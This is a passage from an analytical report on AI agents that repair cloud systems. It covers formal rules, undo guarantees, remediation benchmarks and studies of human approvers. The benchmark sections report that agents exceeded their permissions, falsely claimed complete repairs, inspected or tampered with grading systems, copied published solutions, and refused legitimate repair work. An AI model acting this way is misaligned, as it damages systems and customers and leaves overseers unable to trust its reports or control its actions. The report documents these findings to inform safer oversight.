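Even a perfectly enforced rule may be incomplete. The shop's rule covers deletion, but an agent can also destroy customer data by overwriting it or by deleting the key that decrypts it. The rule permits deleting the key because the key holds no customer data.

One remedy is to list what the agent may do rather than what it may not. Greenlight's default of blocking everything works this way, and *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a paper on repairing systems made of many small services, goes further by letting agents express only seven kinds of repair action. A small trusted program checks each proposal's scope, type and conflicts with other proposals, and if it rejects one, it returns the limit that the proposal broke. Such an agent can't delete a key unless someone has provided an action for deleting keys. But if the shop needs its agent to replace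 old keys, it has to permit some deletions, and somebody must work out which ones are safe.

The translation into logic may also be inaccurate. If the formal rule counts any backup as a copy of the database, the agent could have a valid proof that it may delete the database, even though last night's backup lacks today's orders. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* gives an accuracy of up to 99% for a related product that checks language models' answers against a policy, but that figure applies to unambiguous translations and does not measure Greenlight. Words like "copy" are ambiguous until an engineer defines them, so she should read the formal version of any rule that protects something irreplaceable.

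Some evidence suggests that machine translation of rules can work. Sondera (2026), a company that sells a similar tool, applied its method to an 88-rule policy for medical agents. It reports formalising more of the policy than earlier researchers, who had coded 23 of the rules by hand. It also says the resulting rules blocked all 99 unsafe attempts to change records. If those attempts were independent, the true share that gets through could still be about 3%. The test also cannot reveal dangers that the policy doesn't cover and the testers didn't think of.

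Faithful rules still depend on accurate data. If the company's inventory lists a backup that failed weeks ago, the enforcement software will permit the deletion. Timing can cause the same problem. Suppose two databases are copies of each other and the inventory updates once an hour. The agent may delete the first because the second exists, and a minute later delete the second because the inventory still lists the first.

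Finally, the diagnosis may be wrong. Suppose customers can't pay because the card processor is down, but the agent blames the shop's database. The agent confirms that a complete, current copy exists, then deletes the environment and starts to recreate it. It has followed the rule, the translation is faithful and the inventory is correct. The shop is offline for an hour, and customers still can't pay when it returns. An approver who had seen the card processor's status page would have refused the deletion.

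A company could add a rule that forbids touching the database while the card processor is down, but it can't write one for every mistaken diagnosis. Josh Devon, Sondera's chief executive, says the incidents his company sees come from authorised people giving authorised agents legitimate tasks. He has a commercial interest in this account because he sells a remedy, but it fits this example well.

### How STRATUS undoes a failed fix

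An agent can undo a harmful fix even if its diagnosis was wrong. It tries the fix, measures the result, and reverses the fix if it made things worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a formal guarantee called *transactional no-regression*. The STRATUS system has one agent each for detecting faults, diagnosing them, repairing them and undoing failed repairs.

They first define how badly off the system is. Its severity is

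*μ* = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*

where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service-level agreements (promises about speed or availability), *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and the *w*'s are positive weights. If the whole system is down, *μ* is infinite. Each attempted repair is a *transaction*, a group of commands that either all take effect or all get reversed:

1. The repair agent records the state of the system and its severity.
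2. It runs its commands in order.
3. It measures the severity again. If the system is still up and the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state, and the repair agent can try a different plan.

In one of the paper's examples, severity starts at 15, rises to 22 while the agent takes a service down to patch it, and falls to 11 once the service is back. STRATUS keeps that change. In another example, the agent installs a faulty version, severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

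The guarantee depends on three assumptions: only one agent at a time may change the system, undo restores the recorded state exactly, and no transaction exceeds a fixed number of commands, which Chen and colleagues set at 20.

The proof is by induction. Suppose severity is at most *b*, its level when STRATUS detected the fault. Reading logs doesn't change the system, so severity stays at most *b*. A transaction that STRATUS keeps can't raise severity, and reversing a transaction returns the system to its state before that transaction. So after any number of steps, the system is no worse than when STRATUS detected the fault.

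The guarantee covers only the states between transactions, so it is weaker than it sounds. The levels of 24 and 30 that the paper calls "hidden" are hidden only from the other agents, and customers would have received errors throughout. The 20-command limit only loosely bounds how long those errors could last, since a single command can take an hour.

The proof also assumes that only agents change the system. In a real incident, a spreading fault or rising traffic can push severity above *b* even if STRATUS does nothing. A colleague might also deploy a change in the middle of a transaction, as in the fictional outage from Google's chapter on managing incidents. STRATUS's lock applies only to its own agents, so a company would have to extend it to people and other automation.

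The severity formula matters most because it determines whether STRATUS undoes a fix at all. A billing rerun that charges everyone twice would leave all three counts in the formula unchanged, so STRATUS would not undo it.

#### Results on AIOpsLab and ITBench

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two sets of faults in simulated cloud systems. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS repaired 9 of AIOpsLab's 13 mitigation problems (69.2%), compared with 46.2% for the best competing agent. On ITBench it repaired 9 of 18 (50.0%), compared with 9.2%. Because AIOpsLab has only 13 mitigation problems, the 95% confidence interval for that result is wide, from about 39% to 91%.

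They also removed parts of the system to see what undo contributed.

| Version of STRATUS (GPT-4o, AIOpsLab) | Problems repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo, then try another plan | 69.2% | 13.5 minutes |
| Try another plan without undoing the last one | 23.1% | 20.4 minutes |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 1.2 minutes |

Retrying without undo repaired just one more problem than a single attempt did, while retrying with undo repaired seven more. This is good evidence that failed repairs leave behind changes that make the next repair harder, and that undoing those changes helps.

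The ITBench result is less convincing. In eight problems, STRATUS succeeded by restarting the failing programs one after another, which cleared the simulated fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work in real systems, where a wrong setting or a broken disk would still be there after a restart.

Trial and error also takes time. STRATUS retried at least once in more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems, and at least five times in more than 30%. Its average of 13.5 minutes is longer than the shop's ten-minute wait for an approver, and each failed attempt may hurt customers. A newer model would probably need fewer attempts, but a company that installs undo to avoid the wait for an approver should check that it actually saves time.

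Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, criticise STRATUS for coupling reasoning too tightly with execution. STRATUS prevents its detection and diagnosis agents from changing anything, but its repair agent both plans the fix and runs it. In their system, AOI, the planning agent can't run commands, and the agent that runs them accepts only those on an approved list. This makes an unauthorised change less likely, but an approved command can still be the wrong repair.

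*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey, lists STRATUS's guarantee among several practices for making agents reliable, and notes that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from software repositories and test systems. Test systems have no customers, so they can't show how a failed attempt affects customers.

### Effects that escape undo

So that it can reverse each change, STRATUS saves the affected resource's earlier state on a stack, a list from which it takes the latest entry first. This suits Kubernetes, a widely used platform for running cloud software, because an engineer can describe the state she wants and the platform works towards it. To undo a change, STRATUS gives Kubernetes the old description.

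If an action can't be undone, STRATUS either refuses it or substitutes one that can. When an agent tries to delete a file, for example, STRATUS moves the file to a backup disk instead. Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may miss some destructive actions, and that a repair is hard to undo perfectly when it affects an application's own data or anything outside the system.

| Effect of a wrong fix | What undo can restore | What remains |
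|---|---|---|
| Lost data | Everything in the last working copy | The gap since that copy |
| Sent payments | The shop's own records | Money in the wrong accounts until refunds arrive, and any overdraft fees |
| Leaked passwords or keys | The setting or log entry that exposed them | Anyone who copied them can use them until engineers replace them |
| Emails to customers | The list of messages waiting to go out | The messages already sent, which the shop can only correct |

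Undoing a fix can repeat such an effect. Suppose the billing program has charged half of the customers when an engineer restores the database to its state before the run. The database now shows that nobody has paid, so the next run charges the first half again. Restoring a queue of outgoing emails can send them all a second time. An agent that undoes a repair therefore needs to know what has already left the system, and a record of the shop's internal state doesn't include that information.

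Delaying these effects is better than trying to reverse them. The shop can hold emails in an outbox for fifteen minutes, rename an old database and delete it a week later, and hold the night's payments until someone has checked the totals from a dry run. To reverse an accounting record, the shop adds a correcting entry and keeps the original.

Delay doesn't protect secrets, because a leak takes effect as soon as someone reads it. Strands Box protects some secrets better by giving the agent only a placeholder for each configured key. The network checkpoint substitutes the real key as the request leaves, so an agent that prints all its settings into a public log exposes only the placeholders for those keys.

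### What is left for a person to approve

In the act-or-ask rule, a proof lowers *q*, the chance that a fix is wrong, by removing the mistakes that the rules forbid. Undoing a wrong fix lowers *H*, the harm it does.

In the database environment, a wrong fix costs $5 million and the agent may act alone if *q* is below 0.4%. Suppose 1% of the agent's fixes are wrong, and a rule about customer data blocks three quarters of those. The remaining error rate is about 0.25%, which is low enough to remove the approval gate. But if the rule mostly blocks the less expensive mistakes, the average harm of the rest rises and the threshold falls, so the shop has to know which mistakes the rule blocks as well as how many.

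Being able to undo a fix can make a bigger difference. If the shop keeps the old environment intact for a week and can switch back within an hour, a wrong fix costs about $60,000 in lost business instead of $5 million. The agent could then act alone with an error rate of up to 33%. But if the switch fails 2% of the time, and each failure costs the full $5 million, the average cost of a wrong fix rises to about $159,000 and the acceptable error rate falls to roughly 13%. More than half of that cost comes from failed switches, so engineers may prevent more harm by rehearsing the switch than by approving each rebuild.

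An automatic undo can help when a release rollback causes a crash, but a rollback that removes a security patch raises no alert, so nothing triggers the undo. A rule could forbid the agent from rolling back to any version that lacks the latest security patches, as long as someone keeps the list of patches up to date.

The billing rerun benefits least from these methods. A rule can guarantee that the agent never charges the same invoice twice, and does this better than an approver skimming thousands of invoices. But neither a proof nor a severity score will reveal that the price list is wrong. Someone who knows what the shop normally earns in a night might notice the error by checking the totals while the payments are on hold.

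An engineer who approves a rule also takes on more responsibility than one who approves a single fix, because the agent will act on that rule every time it applies. Greenlight can propose new rules from records of what an agent has done, which saves work but could lead to a risky practice being permitted. If the agent has rebuilt test environments without checking for backups and nothing has gone wrong yet, this will look like normal practice in the logs. The reviewer has to consider what would have happened if one of those environments had held customer data.

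## Laboratory tests of agents that repair cloud systems

The act-or-ask rule needs a value for *q*, the chance that a fix is wrong. One possible source is a remediation benchmark, a standard set of faults in test systems on which researchers compare agents. On some benchmarks, the best agents now repair nearly 80% of the faults. The share they fail to repair isn't a reliable estimate of *q*, because benchmarks differ in what counts as a repair and several don't measure damage elsewhere in the system.

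### From injected fault to score

Researchers deploy a test application, usually on Kubernetes, and send it artificial traffic. A program then injects a fault, so the researchers know what caused the failure. The agent gets telemetry (measurements, logs and records of requests) and tools for changing the system. When it reports that it has finished, a checker tests whether the agent restored service.

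Yang and colleagues include the log of one such task, in which their system AOI repairs a hotel-booking application. The injector deletes the StorageClass, a setting that defines which disks Kubernetes can provide, and redeploys the application. The databases then wait for disks that Kubernetes can't provide, and the services that need the databases keep crashing.

The agent lists the application's programs and sees that some are waiting and others are crashing, so it suspects storage. It inspects the databases' requests for disks and finds an error message naming the missing StorageClass. It recreates the StorageClass, deletes the stuck requests so that the databases can obtain disks, and restarts every program. After confirming that everything is running, it submits its work. The checker finds all 12 programs running and every service healthy, so it records a success. The repair took 13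 rounds and 19 minutes.

The deleted requests had no disks attached, so no data was lost. In a live system, deleting a request with a disk attached can also delete the disk's data. Neither of the two checks in the log examines the data, so the agent could have passed both even if the databases were empty.

### What AIOpsLab, ITBench and SREGym count as a repair

The hotel task belongs to AIOpsLab. *RIVA* (2026), which also tests agents on AIOpsLab, describes it as an open-source framework from Microsoft Research. AIOpsLab has separate tasks for detecting a fault, locating the faulty component, finding the root cause, and mitigating the fault. Only 13 of the 86 tasks that Yang and colleagues used were mitigation tasks. Fu, Drabla and colleagues explain in *Incident-Arena* (2026) that an agent passes a mitigation task if every service is up afterwards.

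Of ITBench's 94 scenarios, 42 concern site reliability and the rest cover other IT work such as security. ITBench counts a fault as mitigated when the alert clears, which is why STRATUS could pass eight problems by restarting programs. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) add in *SREGym* that the fault injectors in AIOpsLab and ITBench run as visible programs, which an agent can find and switch off. Six ITBench scenarios rely on Chaos Mesh, as did the experiment by Dai and colleagues. Chaos Mesh produces symptoms without an underlying defect, so the only true repair is to switch it off.

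Early scores on these benchmarks were low. When Yang and colleagues ran AIOpsLab's reference agent with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the agent repaired 1 of the 13 faults in a single attempt. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the same agent repaired 10.

Clark and colleagues built SREGym to be harder than the two older benchmarks. Of its 90 problems, 34 come from those benchmarks, 43 are new but have similar faults, and 13 involve kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lack, such as failing disks. SREGym also adds noise (brief, unrelated disturbances) that an agent has to tell apart from the real fault. The agent submits a written diagnosis and then a repair. A language model grades the diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions, and ordinary software checks that the fault is gone and the system has recovered.

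The grading of diagnoses is fairly reliable. On a sample of 100, the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with a human expert 95% of the time. Two other models agreed with the expert 85% and 88% of the time. One concern is that Sonnet 4.6 also powers some of the agents it grades.

### Finding the cause and repairing the fault

Clark and colleagues tested STRATUS and two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The table shows single-attempt scores, averaged over three separate runs per problem.

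| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

With Sonnet 4.6, 30% of STRATUS's successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Clark and colleagues saw two reasons. Sometimes the agent responded to a symptom with a remedy that usually works, without identifying the cause. In other cases it detected that the fault persisted and changed its approach. An approver who judged the fix by the agent's explanation would have had good reason to refuse a fix that worked or led to one that worked.

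A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a repair either. In tests without noise, the agents failed to repair between 11% and 32% of the faults they had diagnosed correctly. Fu and colleagues cite a worse result from R2Act, another 2026 benchmark, where 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents got an invalid repair. A vendor's diagnosis score is therefore a poor guide to whether its agent should be allowed to change anything.

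On AIOpsLab, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 10 of 13 faults but identified the root cause in only 2 of 13 tasks. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model is good at recognising standard remedies but bad at causal reasoning. Part of the gap may come from the grading, because AIOpsLab requires a diagnosis to match fixed labels, and Clark and colleagues found that checkers of this kind often reject correct answers.

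When the tests included noise, agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly they saw, a tendency that could matter more in production. In one problem, the front end of a demonstration web shop was missing a setting. STRATUS attributed the fault to another component's low memory limit, and Claude Code attributed it to the monitoring software. Neither inspected the front end in any run. After a mistake like this, the agent typically raises the memory limit, which doesn't fix the fault and adds a change that someone may later have to explain.

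The 13 new kinds of failure were harder still. Without noise, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems from older benchmarks, but only 28.2% of the new ones. In one new problem, a disk returned intermittent errors. Three agents each attempted it three times without noise, and none suggested that the disk might be faulty.

### AOI: separate agents for planning, looking and changing

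AOI divides the work among four agents. The Observer plans but can't run commands. The Probe runs commands that only read the system. The Executor makes changes, using an approved list of 47 command patterns. The Compressor summarizes the commands' output, and the Observer sees only these summaries. In each round, the Observer decides whether to look further, make a change or submit.

Yang and colleagues argue that this makes the system more capable as well as safer, because it gathers evidence before it changes anything. With GPT-4o-mini and one attempt per task, AOI repaired 7 of AIOpsLab's 13 faults, compared with 3 for STRATUS. This supports their claim about capability, although 13 faults is a small sample. It is weaker evidence of safety, because a success rate doesn't count harmful commands. In the hotel task, for example, the approved patterns let the Executor delete storage requests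 and restart the whole application.

The headline success rate of 66.3% across all 86 tasks is a best-of-five score for Qwen3-14B, a model small enough for a company to run on its own computers. The average for a single run was 38.6%. For repairs alone, the best-of-five score was 46.2% and the single-run average was 23.1%, or 3 faults out of 13.

AOI repaired exactly three faults in each of five runs, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a fixed limit on its ability. Their task-by-task results don't quite support this, because AOI repaired only two of the same faults every time, while the third varied among four others. An engineer who watched AOI repair one of those four would have greatly overestimated how reliably it could repair that fault.

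#### Learning from failed attempts

The training used only successes, although the paper's subtitle refers to turning failed attempts into training signals. Yang and colleagues trained the Observer on 23 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. For each step, the Observer generated four candidate decisions, an AI judge scored them, and training reinforced the ones that scored above the group's average. They trained another model, the Evolver, to write improved command sequences, using 49 of Sonnet's successful runs. The Evolver then wrote a corrected plan for each of 37 runs in which Sonnet had failed, and the Observer received the plan as guidance for a new attempt.

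On 63 tasks outside its training set, the trained Observer raised AOI's average single-run score from 33.7% to 42.9%, slightly above Sonnet's 41.3%. But the comparison is biased against Sonnet, because the 63 tasks include all 37 that it had failed and leave out 23 that it had solved. On the full benchmark, Sonnet scored 57.0%.

The training didn't improve repairs. AOI's score on the seven mitigation tasks in this set stayed at 14.3%, while Sonnet's was 57.1%. Most of the gain came from detecting faults. Yang and colleagues explain that they trained the planner, whereas the untrained Executor writes the repair commands. The Evolver's plans raised the untrained system's average on the 37 tasks that Sonnet failed from 24.9% to 29.7%, but no version of AOI solved any of the three mitigation tasks among them.

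### Repairs that leave damage behind

Incident-Arena, from October 2026, uses stricter checks and tests newer models. Fu and colleagues wrote 20 tasks for three applications: the online-shop software Saleor, the business software ERPNext, and a workplace chat system they built themselves. An agent must pass every check to pass a task. After the agent finishes, artificial traffic continues for three minutes while the checker measures speed and errors. The checker also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts, and checks that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what the task allowed.

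Each of the ten pairings of agent and model made three independent attempts at every task at each available reasoning setting, for 3,000 attempts in all. Scores are the percentage of individual attempts that passed. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and scored 64.3% at its best reasoning setting, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54%. Across all ten pairings, little more than a third of attempts passed.

In 448 attempts, or 15%, the agent changed a setting it had no permission to change, usually in a different part of the system from the fault. Vague instructions may make this worse. Fu and colleagues cite a separate study in which coding agents given underspecified instructions overstepped their limits in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

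Agents also often claimed success falsely. On tasks with more than one fault, they made only part of the reference repair in 595 attempts, and declared the job complete in 549 of those. This may not be deliberate, since an agent may stop looking for faults once the alert stops. Either way, an agent's report of success is not enough reason to close an incident.

Agents carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but only 59% of these passed. About half of the rest failed only because the service had not recovered, often because a backlog or duplicate records remained. Nearly all the others failed a safety check, for example because the agent raised a limit on database connections correctly and later raised it too far. Across the eight models that had the same five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, a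 difference that could be due to chance, while the cost per attempt more than doubled.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 pairings of an agent and a model on 12 tasks, including failed storage and crashed database servers. The agents had full administrator rights. The best pairing, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, completed 77.8% of single attempts perfectly and solved 83.3% of the tasks when the best of three attempts counted. Across all pairings, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% on whether the agent cleaned up afterwards. Only two tasks had cleanup checks, so the last figure may not apply elsewhere.

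An AI reviewer flagged 27 of 16,511 recorded commands as risky, and 22 of those were attempts to inspect the grading system. The others included deleting live copies of a database's data. The reviewer probably missed many risky commands. One task required the agent to recover a database from its log of recent changes, and opening the database before copying the log could destroy the evidence needed for recovery. Agents in 13 of the 18 pairings made this kind of mistake at least once. A command that seems only to inspect a system can therefore do permanent damage, and separating agents that inspect from agents that make changes, as AOI does, won't necessarily prevent it.

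*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) directly measures damage to healthy services. Over 500 simulated trials, a language model without safeguards restored the system 64% of the time and degraded 25.6% of the services that the fault had not affected. GuardedAct, which first tries each fix in an isolated copy, restored the system 87.4% of the time and degraded 5.2% of those services. When a fix failed its health check, GuardedAct rolled it back successfully 90% of the time. That rate would be too low for the shop's database environment, because if the switch back to the old environment failed 10% of the time, the agent could act alone only with an error rate below 3.6%, compared with 33% if the switch always worked.

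### Estimating *q* from benchmark scores

A benchmark score is the share of incidents counted as resolved, whereas *q* is the chance that a particular kind of fix is wrong. An agent that gives up fails the task but does no harm, and an agent that deletes the wrong data may still pass if nobody checks for it. Benchmark scores also combine different kinds of action. Clark and colleagues did count commands by type, and found that restarts and related rollout commands made up 29% to 40% of the changes that Claude Code and Codex made, and deletions 5% to 11%. To estimate *q* for deletions, the shop would also need to know how many of the deletions were wrong.

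The benchmarks are small, so even a perfect score would prove little. The table shows the highest error rate an agent could still have after solving every problem once, at 95% confidence and assuming the problems are independent.

| Benchmark | Repair problems | A leading single-attempt score | Possible error rate after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | 13 | 76.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 21% |
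| SREGym | 90 | 78.5% (STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 3.3% |
| InfraBench | 12 | 77.8% (Claude Fable 5) | 22% |
| Incident-Arena | 20 | 59% (GPT-6 Astra) | 14% |

The database environment requires an error rate below 0.4%, which none of these benchmarks could establish. Running each problem more often would not fix this, because repeated runs of one fault are not independent. The little evidence on databases is discouraging. In DBA-Bench, which Fu and colleagues cite, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults in live databases, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method.

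Rollbacks are more promising because the shop needs only 14 error-free ones, and a benchmark could easily include that many varied incidents. The closest evidence for the billing rerun is a group of Incident-Arena tasks in which the fault creates duplicate or inconsistent records. The agents left such records behind in 507 failed attempts.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey, recommends giving an agent a higher level of authority only after tests at that level show that the system recovers and the side effects are acceptable. By that standard, a good diagnosis score justifies letting an agent read logs, and a good score on restarts justifies letting it perform them.

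### How closely the tests resemble production

Most of these benchmarks run small demonstration applications. Fu and colleagues instead use software that real companies run, including a chat system with 45 services. They caution that 13 of their 20 tasks come from that one system and that the results don't extend to production systems in general.

Test faults are also simpler and more familiar than many real ones. Clark and colleagues address this with noise, simultaneous faults, and a design that can combine its faults and components in 3,623 ways. However, their results cover only the 90 problems they selected, and engineers still can't inject a kind of fault they haven't thought of.

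An agent can experiment in these tests without harming real customers. When its first diagnosis was wrong, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts per SREGym run, but each run counts as one attempt in the score. The tests also set artificial deadlines of 30 minutes in SREGym and an hour in Incident-Arena, with no penalty for each minute of outage. Claude Code averaged about 12 minutes per SREGym problem, including problems on which it ran out of time. That average, like STRATUS's time on AIOpsLab, is longer than the shop's wait for an approver.

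Some agents found ways to cheat. In InfraBench, one downloaded the published solution twice, and Gao and colleagues kept the affected scores but disclosed the cheating. Fu and colleagues block access to code-hosting sites, inject new faults into the public applications, and have other agents try to cheat before they release a task. They needed these precautions because an agent had run its own code on the grading machine in an earlier version. Blocking websites can't remove what a model learned in training, so published problems become less informative as new models appear.

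Benchmarks can also underestimate agents. Some model providers' security safeguards made models refuse legitimate repair tasks, and Fu and colleagues counted a task as failed after three retries. Such a refusal is weak evidence about the model's skill, but it could also happen during a real outage, and an engineer would then have to do the repair by hand.

A high score may also mean only that the incidents were easy. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) criticises open-source tools for publishing accuracy figures without comparing them with results when the language model is switched off. The shop could make a similar comparison by replaying its own past incidents, which no model is likely to have seen, with both the agent and a plain restart script. If the script does as well, the shop doesn't need the agent for those faults.

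## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Existing benchmarks are too small to show that an agent can safely recreate the shop's database environment alone, so the shop will probably keep an approver for that fix. How well she protects the shop depends on the share of harmful actions she catches. This is *r* in the act-or-ask rule, so far set at 50% as a guess. In recent experiments, people caught between 5% and 76% of harmful actions. The approver may also have to do the repair herself if she refuses the agent's fix or the agent breaks down, and older research suggests that supervising automation makes people worse at doing the work themselves.

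### How often people catch a harmful action

The largest body of usage data comes from Anthropic's Claude Code, which asks users for approval before running commands that could do harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Because most commands are safe, a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of *approval fatigue*, in which people who face many requests stop reading them. But there are other signs of it. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with no prompts at all.

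Anthropic then measured the catch rate directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the act-or-ask rule would let the agent recreate the database environment without asking at an error rate of up to 1.5%, instead of 0.4%.

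Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment where mistakes would have no consequences for them, and engineers would probably be more careful with their own production systems. The fall during long sessions may partly reflect differences between the people who had short and long sessions. Even so, the catch rate would have to be several times higher in real work to reach 50%.

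People did much better in two smaller experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Excluding a harmless phone call to the airport, which 88% of them allowed, they blocked about 68%.

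*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers caught 45% of those.

The difference probably has a lot to do with how common the harmful actions were. They made up half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment and more than a third in Yan's, whereas Anthropic's testers saw just one among many routine commands. An approver in production is in a situation more like the testers'. If the agent gets one database fix in 250 wrong, she may approve correct fixes for years before she sees a wrong one.

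The approver also needs some sign that the fix is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling confident. Many checked the code, but with generic tests that could not have revealed the defect. In the shop, a failed restart is a visible failure, and a billing run that uses the wrong price list is a silent defect. An approver is therefore likely to be least useful on the fix she has the most time to review, unless she is given a check designed for that kind of error.

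### Automation bias before language models

Psychologists described the same behaviour in cockpits and control rooms decades ago. They call it *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines the two kinds of error this bias causes in its review of the research. People make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem the machine did not flag.

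The classic experiment is reported in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students flew a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges, and half of them also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The computer was usually right, but it sometimes missed an event or gave bad advice. The students knew that the gauges were always accurate. Students without the computer responded to nearly all events, while those with it responded to only about 60% of the events it missed. When the computer's advice contradicted the gauges, students followed the advice about two thirds of the time.

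The students could have caught every one of these errors by looking at the gauges. Giving approvers access to the evidence is therefore not enough, because they may not look at it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes these students as flight crews, which overstates how well the result applies to professionals.

Professionals may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Of the nine, five used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly, and three tested experts on their own tasks but saw only a weak effect. An on-call engineer is an expert with a stake in the outcome, which is a good reason not to apply Anthropic's 13.6% to her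 directly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. An on-call engineer can approve a fix with one click, but if she refuses it, the shop is still broken and she has no plan for repairing it. Refusing will be easier if the agent offers an alternative or another engineer can take over the diagnosis.

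Experts make errors of commission in real operations. Amazon traced one of its incidents in early 2026 to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Because the engineer made the change, an approval gate on the agent's actions would not have prevented the incident.

### Taking over from the automation

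A company might accept a weak approver if she can at least repair the system when the agent can't. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult. Her examples came from industrial plants and aircraft, but her argument applies to on-call work:

1. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, including the cases they could not foresee.
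2. The operator spends most of her time watching a system that rarely fails. People can't stay attentive to something uneventful for more than about half an hour.
3. To take over, she has to know what state the system is in, but she has not been controlling it and needs time to find out.
4. Her skills fade without practice. She also learns to handle unusual situations by handling ordinary ones, which the machine now does.
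5. She takes over only when something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than she would for routine control.

If the shop's agent resolves 95 of every 100 incidents, the engineers get the five hardest, without the practice they used to get from the other 95. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs people, may require the greatest investment in training its operators. She also warned that the first generation of supervisors can be misleadingly good because they learned to do the work by hand. A company that introduces an agent this year still has engineers who have handled hundreds of incidents, but the people it hires in five years may have handled none.

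Later experiments partly confirm this. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. Automating more of a task tended to reduce people's workload, and it improved performance as long as the automation worked. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and understood less about what was happening. These problems were most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

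On Google's scale, that boundary falls roughly between L1, where the engineer still chooses the fix, and L2, where she only approves it. If the finding carries over to cloud operations, much of the loss occurs while engineers still approve each fix, and removing that approval at L3 may add less to the loss than managers expect. A team that wants its engineers to keep understanding the billing system could have the agent present evidence about a failed run without recommending what to do. This is an extrapolation, though, because none of the 18 experiments involved language models or cloud incidents.

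Some skills fade more than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising failed instruments. The equivalent in the shop would be an engineer who still knows the rollback command but can no longer work out whether a rollback is the right fix.

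### Should engineers keep their manual skills?

Papapanagiotou and colleagues want Google's engineers to set limits for agents and select the data used to evaluate them, instead of preserving manual skills. Their case is reasonable for routine mitigations. If software drains cells thousands of times a year and checks spare capacity first, an engineer who practises doing it by hand spends time on a skill she will hardly ever need.

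The new role still depends on experience from the old one, however, because setting sensible limits requires knowing how a system fails. Google also evaluates its agents against records of how engineers handled past incidents, and experts verify the best of those records. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system suggests which action worked, and she accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. If agents handle most incidents, fewer people will produce such records, and the experts who verify them will have less recent experience.

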